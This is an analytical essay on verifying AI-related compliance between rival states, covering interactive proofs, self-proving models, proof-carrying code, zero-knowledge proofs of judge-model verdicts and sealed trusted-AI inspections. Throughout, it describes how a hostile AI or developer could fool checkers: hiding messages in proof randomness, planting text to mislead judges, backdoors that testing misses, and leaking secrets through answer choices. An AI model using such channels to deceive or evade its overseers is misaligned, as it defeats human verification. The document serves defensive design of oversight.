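Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak party can get reliable answers from a much stronger one that may be lying. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff's definition of an interactive proof. The prover has unlimited time and memory, while the verifier's work may grow only moderately with the length of the claim. An honest prover must almost always be able to convince the verifier of a true claim.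 The verifier must almost never accept a false one, whatever the prover does, so the prover could be a hostile state or an AI system that nobody understands.

Some proofs can be checked without questioning the prover. In graph colouring, for example, each point in a network must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding a colouring can be very hard, but a prover that has one can write it down, and the verifier only has to check that the two points on each line have different colours. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this sort of proof to one in a book, which the reader checks without asking the author anything.

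Now suppose the prover claims that no valid colouring exists. A network of 100 points has 3^100 possible colourings, about 5 × 10^47, and nobody knows a form of short written proof that would always show they all fail. But a formula can be written that equals 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for any other, so its sum over all the colourings is the number of valid ones. The sum-check protocol lets the prover show in 100 rounds that this sum is zero.

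*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes a 1992 result by Adi Shamir. He proved that every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof. Many of these proofs would take the prover longer than the age of the universe, so the theorem describes what a verifier could check if someone had the proof.

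Language models normally answer without proof. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which learn to prove to a fixed checking program that their answers are correct. Suppose someone asks for the largest number that divides both 212 and 188. The model answers 4 and gives the numbers 8 and −9 as proof. The program confirms that 4 divides both, and that 8 × 212 − 9 × 188 = 4. Any number that divides both 212 and 188 must therefore divide 4 as well, so 4 is the largest.

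Training determines how often such a model manages to prove its answers, but it doesn't affect the checking program, which rejects a wrong answer from any model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a limit on false acceptance that holds for every strategy of the prover from an average error over a set of tasks. A benchmark score is only an average, and a state that wants to deceive will not stick to typical tasks.

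People have to write the checking program by hand, which they can do for arithmetic but not for most questions about a company's conduct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) therefore trains a small model to check the answers of a larger one. This covers more tasks, but a trained checker can be wrong, and a strong prover may find the cases it gets wrong.

Human checkers have the same weakness. Suppose an AI system writes a report arguing that a developer complied, and an inspector overlooks a flaw in one report out of ten. If three inspectors make their mistakes independently, all three overlook the same flaw in only one report out of 1,000. If they share a blind spot, that could rise to one in ten. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions that its authors' earlier guarantees assumed an idealised checker and independent rounds.

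Even a valid proof does not show what else the AI system did. Suppose it wrote the software that a developer uses to generate zero-knowledge proofs. Such proofs contain random numbers that hide the weights, and the software could choose those numbers to encode a message, as in the subliminal channel that Simmons found in signatures. The proof checker would still accept the proofs because their claims are true. To prevent this, the developer could have its own staff write the program that produces the random numbers from a seed, and then check that two independent programs generate exactly the same proof.

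### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose basing much of society's protection against powerful AI on the same principle. They argue that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem", and call their approach the only path to guaranteed control. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, turn them into ordinary programs and prove that the programs meet a specification. People would control the specification, and AI would help make sure it is complete.

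Each program would come with its proof, an idea that George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis as proof-carrying code. Chips would run only programs that have a suitable proof. Under an AI agreement, this might be a proof that the program performs fewer than a stated number of operations. A developer could evade this limit by splitting a large training run into many small programs, so the chips would also have to keep a joint count of operations.

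In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and the proofs. The best result they could cite then was a Meta system that had proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection. Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that they were right to expect rapid progress on those steps. Writing specifications has not become easier at the same rate. Under their scheme, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety, but nobody can yet write down which DNA sequences are harmless to people. A rule that the machine needs signatures from two officials is easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with well-specified problems of this kind, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials.

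They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. They call this view controversial. If they are right, an agreement that covers today's models can use the approach only on the software and machinery around those models.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was "quite unconvinced" that provably safe general AI is feasible. He pointed out that a proof about a machine in the real world depends on current physics and could lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. According to the paper itself, proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

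Goertzel's objection seems strongest for claims about what a system will do to people or the environment, where the proof is only as good as its model of the world. It matters less for a claim that a program stays under a set number of operations. The objection about complexity is also weaker than it looks, because under a rule that requires proofs, systems without them would not run. The question is then how much people would lose by doing without those systems. Scher and Thiergart estimate that provably safe AI is 3 to 15 years away, counting from late 2024.

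### A judge whose verdict comes with a proof

Many rules can't be written as formulas, but an AI system could judge whether a company has followed them. Suppose an agreement bans research on using AI to design new pathogens, and an inspectorate wants to know whether a company's code and training logs contain any. The inspection might go as follows.

1. Both governments approve a list of ten judge models whose weights are public. They also agree on the instructions and on the only two answers a judge may give, "compliant" and "not compliant".
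2. The company publishes *R*, the Merkle root of its code and logs.
3. Only then do the two sides draw one judge from the list, using a random number that they generate together.
4. The company runs that judge on its own machines and sends the verdict with a zero-knowledge proof.
5. The inspectorate runs a proof checker.

The proof establishes this statement, in which *J* is the chosen judge and *v* the verdict:

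*There is evidence E behind the root R such that J, given the agreed instructions and E, answers v.*

The company cannot use a friendlier model, change the verdict or edit the logs after the draw. The statement also has to fix any random choices the judge makes. Otherwise, if the judge wrongly cleared a violator in 5 per cent of runs, a violating company could try 60 seeds in private and have about a 95 per cent chance of being cleared at least once.

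A proof of the judge's output can be valid even if the judge reasons badly. Allen and colleagues note that people may distrust a program because it does not reflect what they intended, because it runs on the wrong inputs, or because someone has altered its output. The proof addresses the last of these by showing that a particular program produced the output from a particular input. It cannot show that the judge understands the ban, that the logs are complete, or that nobody has planted a sentence in them to mislead the judge.

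FlashProve hides the model's weights and shows the text, while this inspection needs public weights and secret text. It would be fast enough, since one GPU running at 110 tokens a second could cover a million tokens of evidence in about 2.5 hours. But FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the judge would have to read the evidence in at least 977 separate pieces and could not connect an order for equipment in one piece with an experiment in another. A judge that wrongly flags one piece in 1,000 would also flag an honest company at least once in 62 per cent of inspections. With pieces of 16,000 tokens, the length Attestable reports, there would be 63 pieces and about a 6 per cent chance of a false alarm.

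Short texts suit the method better. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country could develop a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into types, and another country would run it on every input and output of its AI models. The classifier would output only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee with no outside connection could investigate suspicious cases. They think this could add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the models. Most single exchanges would probably fit into a short window, and the inspectorate could ask for proofs on a random sample.

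A classifier of this kind can miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation probably takes many requests. If it catches only 5 per cent of them and its mistakes are independent, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100. But a user who finds a wording that always gets through can keep using it without being caught.

This is why Scher and Thiergart want to hide the classifier's workings from the country that runs it. Zero-knowledge proofs make that difficult, because whoever generates the proof needs both the judge's weights and the text it reads. If the company has the weights, it can privately test its logs against the judge and reword them until they pass. Drawing the judge after the company has committed to its logs helps, but the company could prepare logs that fool all ten judges. Cryptographers can split the computation so that neither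 side sees the other's part, but the fastest such system that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes per token.

Each government also has to decide whether to trust a judge that the other may have influenced. Each could nominate its own judge, so that they needn't agree on one, and require proven verdicts from both, with any "not compliant" verdict going to a panel of people. A hidden tendency in the American judge to clear American companies would then have little effect, because the Chinese judge would check the same logs. If the Chinese judge ruled against every American company, the bias would soon be obvious. Bias against only a few chosen companies would be harder to notice, and the theorem on undetectable backdoors means that testing may not reveal it. The same planted sentence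 could also mislead both judges, especially if their developers trained them on similar text.

### An AI system that reads the secrets

Cryptographic protocols exist largely because the participants have no third party they all trust. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that a capable AI model could be that third party. Their simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the input format, and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Cryptography already solves this case, so the proposal is meant for tasks that nobody can write as a circuit, the network of simple operations that cryptographic methods need.

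One of their examples is close to an AI inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data unsafely, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. Both agree on a model and its instructions. The model reads the code and has access to the database, and the system releases only "YES" or "NO".

For this to work, the model must be capable and trustworthy, and it must keep no memory of what it reads. The surrounding system must control everything that goes in and out, and the parties must be able to verify that it does. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into the hardware. Inspectors would compare radiographs of the chip with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory. This is close to the information barrier that arms-control specialists designed for warheads, and both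 sides would again have to ask who built the device.

Shumailov and colleagues describe the guarantees as heuristic and doubt that anyone could fully prove completeness or soundness, because a request in ordinary language does not correspond to an exact mathematical function. When the paper appeared, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data in the chip's memory confidential or guarantee that none remained afterwards, so operators would have had to isolate the machines and switch them off between jobs. In practice, the parties could confirm which model was running only if its weights were public, and public weights let an attacker prepare misleading inputs in advance. The paper also assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found no known backdoors, which is most of the problem for two rival states.

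They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task that cryptography handles well. They gave it 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether the colouring was valid. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings. Newer models would presumably do better, but a program of a few lines does this check without error. The model succeeded more often when asked to write code for the check. When a task has an exact answer, it is therefore better to have the AI system write the checking program, which people can read, than to have it give the verdict.

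Duddu and He say they are the first to build and test such a system. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside trusted execution environments from Intel and Nvidia. The hardware signs statements that tie each answer to hashes of the model and its inputs. Signing added less than 0.2 per cent to the computing time, while FlashProve's proofs take 72 to 94 times as much computation as the answer. However, the signatures are only as reliable as the chip makers' keys. Duddu and He have the model generate a fixed number of tokens for every answer so that response time does not reveal the answer's length, but they do not address attacks that infer secrets from the protected hardware's behaviour.

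Sealing the model does not stop it from revealing secrets in its answers. In one experiment, three models answered questions about a private document but were supposed to protect certain names, places and dates. Carefully worded questions made two of them reveal protected items every time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model screen the answers and rewrite suspicious ones. Across all their experiments, this reduced leaks to 5 per cent or less on average. Screening added 8.6 seconds to an answer that took 2 to 3 seconds, and rewriting, when needed, added another 29.4.

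A rival state that could ask 100 questions, each with a 5 per cent chance of leaking a secret, would almost certainly learn at least one. The true rate may be higher, because the experiments counted only secrets that a detection program had marked beforehand. Inspectors can avoid most of this risk by restricting the model's answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whatever the model does, while a 500-token explanation could carry up to 8,500 bits if each token carries 17, enough for 33 encryption keys of 256 bits.

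Restricting the answers is harder when the AI system has to do more than read. Good tests of a dangerous ability may require many rounds of trying different prompts and fine-tuning the model, with direct access to its weights. No developer would let a rival government's experts do this. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the countries jointly design an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would run the tests inside a data centre both countries trust and would release only a harmless result. They call this zero-knowledge work, but they use the term loosely and give no simulator argument to show that nothing leaks.

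In late 2024 they rated such uses of AI as moderately feasible within one to four years. They warned that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy, and that models would have to become much better at resisting manipulation. They also doubted that most of the mechanisms they surveyed, including this one, would hold up against superintelligent AI. Joint design is supposed to assure both countries that the bot has no backdoor, but it could do so only if the countries controlled the whole training together, including the random numbers, because inspecting the finished bot might not reveal one.

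### Where a trusted AI system is still needed

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that people can check a proof whatever the intentions of the AI that wrote it. An inspectorate can therefore use an AI it doesn't trust for any task whose result a simple program can check. The table shows whether some jobs an inspectorate might give an AI system meet this condition.

| Job | What people or a simple program can check | What they still have to trust |
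|---|---|---|
| Prove that a protocol is sound | The whole proof | Their own definitions and the kernel |
| Look for a flaw in a proof system | A forged proof, if the AI system produces one | The AI system's skill and honesty if it finds nothing |
| Look for forbidden work in a log | The passage it points to | The same, if it finds nothing |
| Grade written answers in a safety test | That the agreed grader ran | The grader's judgement |
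| Decide whether a project counts as weapons research | That the agreed judge ran | The judge, or a panel of people |

For the last two jobs, the parties still have to trust their choice of judge, because a proof cannot show which judge they should use. Even so, a proof is better than a sealed machine with an unknown model inside. The parties can argue about the judge before any case arises, test it on cases whose answers they know, and be sure that the same judge decides every case.

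Search tasks fall in between. If an AI system reports a violation, people can check what it found, so it does not matter who trained the system. If it finds nothing, that result is only as reliable as the system's ability and honesty. The verifier should therefore choose the system, since the verifier has the most reason to want a thorough search. The developer does not need to trust the system's conclusions, but does need to be sure that it cannot leak secrets.

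Two rival states could build an inspection on this division. The verifier's AI system would read the developer's committed logs inside a sealed room and could output only line numbers. For a log of ten million lines, each number carries at most 24 bits. The developer would show those lines to a small panel that both sides accept, using the Merkle root to prove they are the originals. The agreement could allow only ten numbers per inspection, to limit how many valuable lines a hostile system could expose.

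The searcher could still pass its owner about 240 bits of information in all through its choice of lines, so the developer might insist that only the panel sees the line numbers. A clean result would reassure the verifier, which knows its own system. Other governments would have to trust that the verifier had sent a competent searcher, unless they could send their own.
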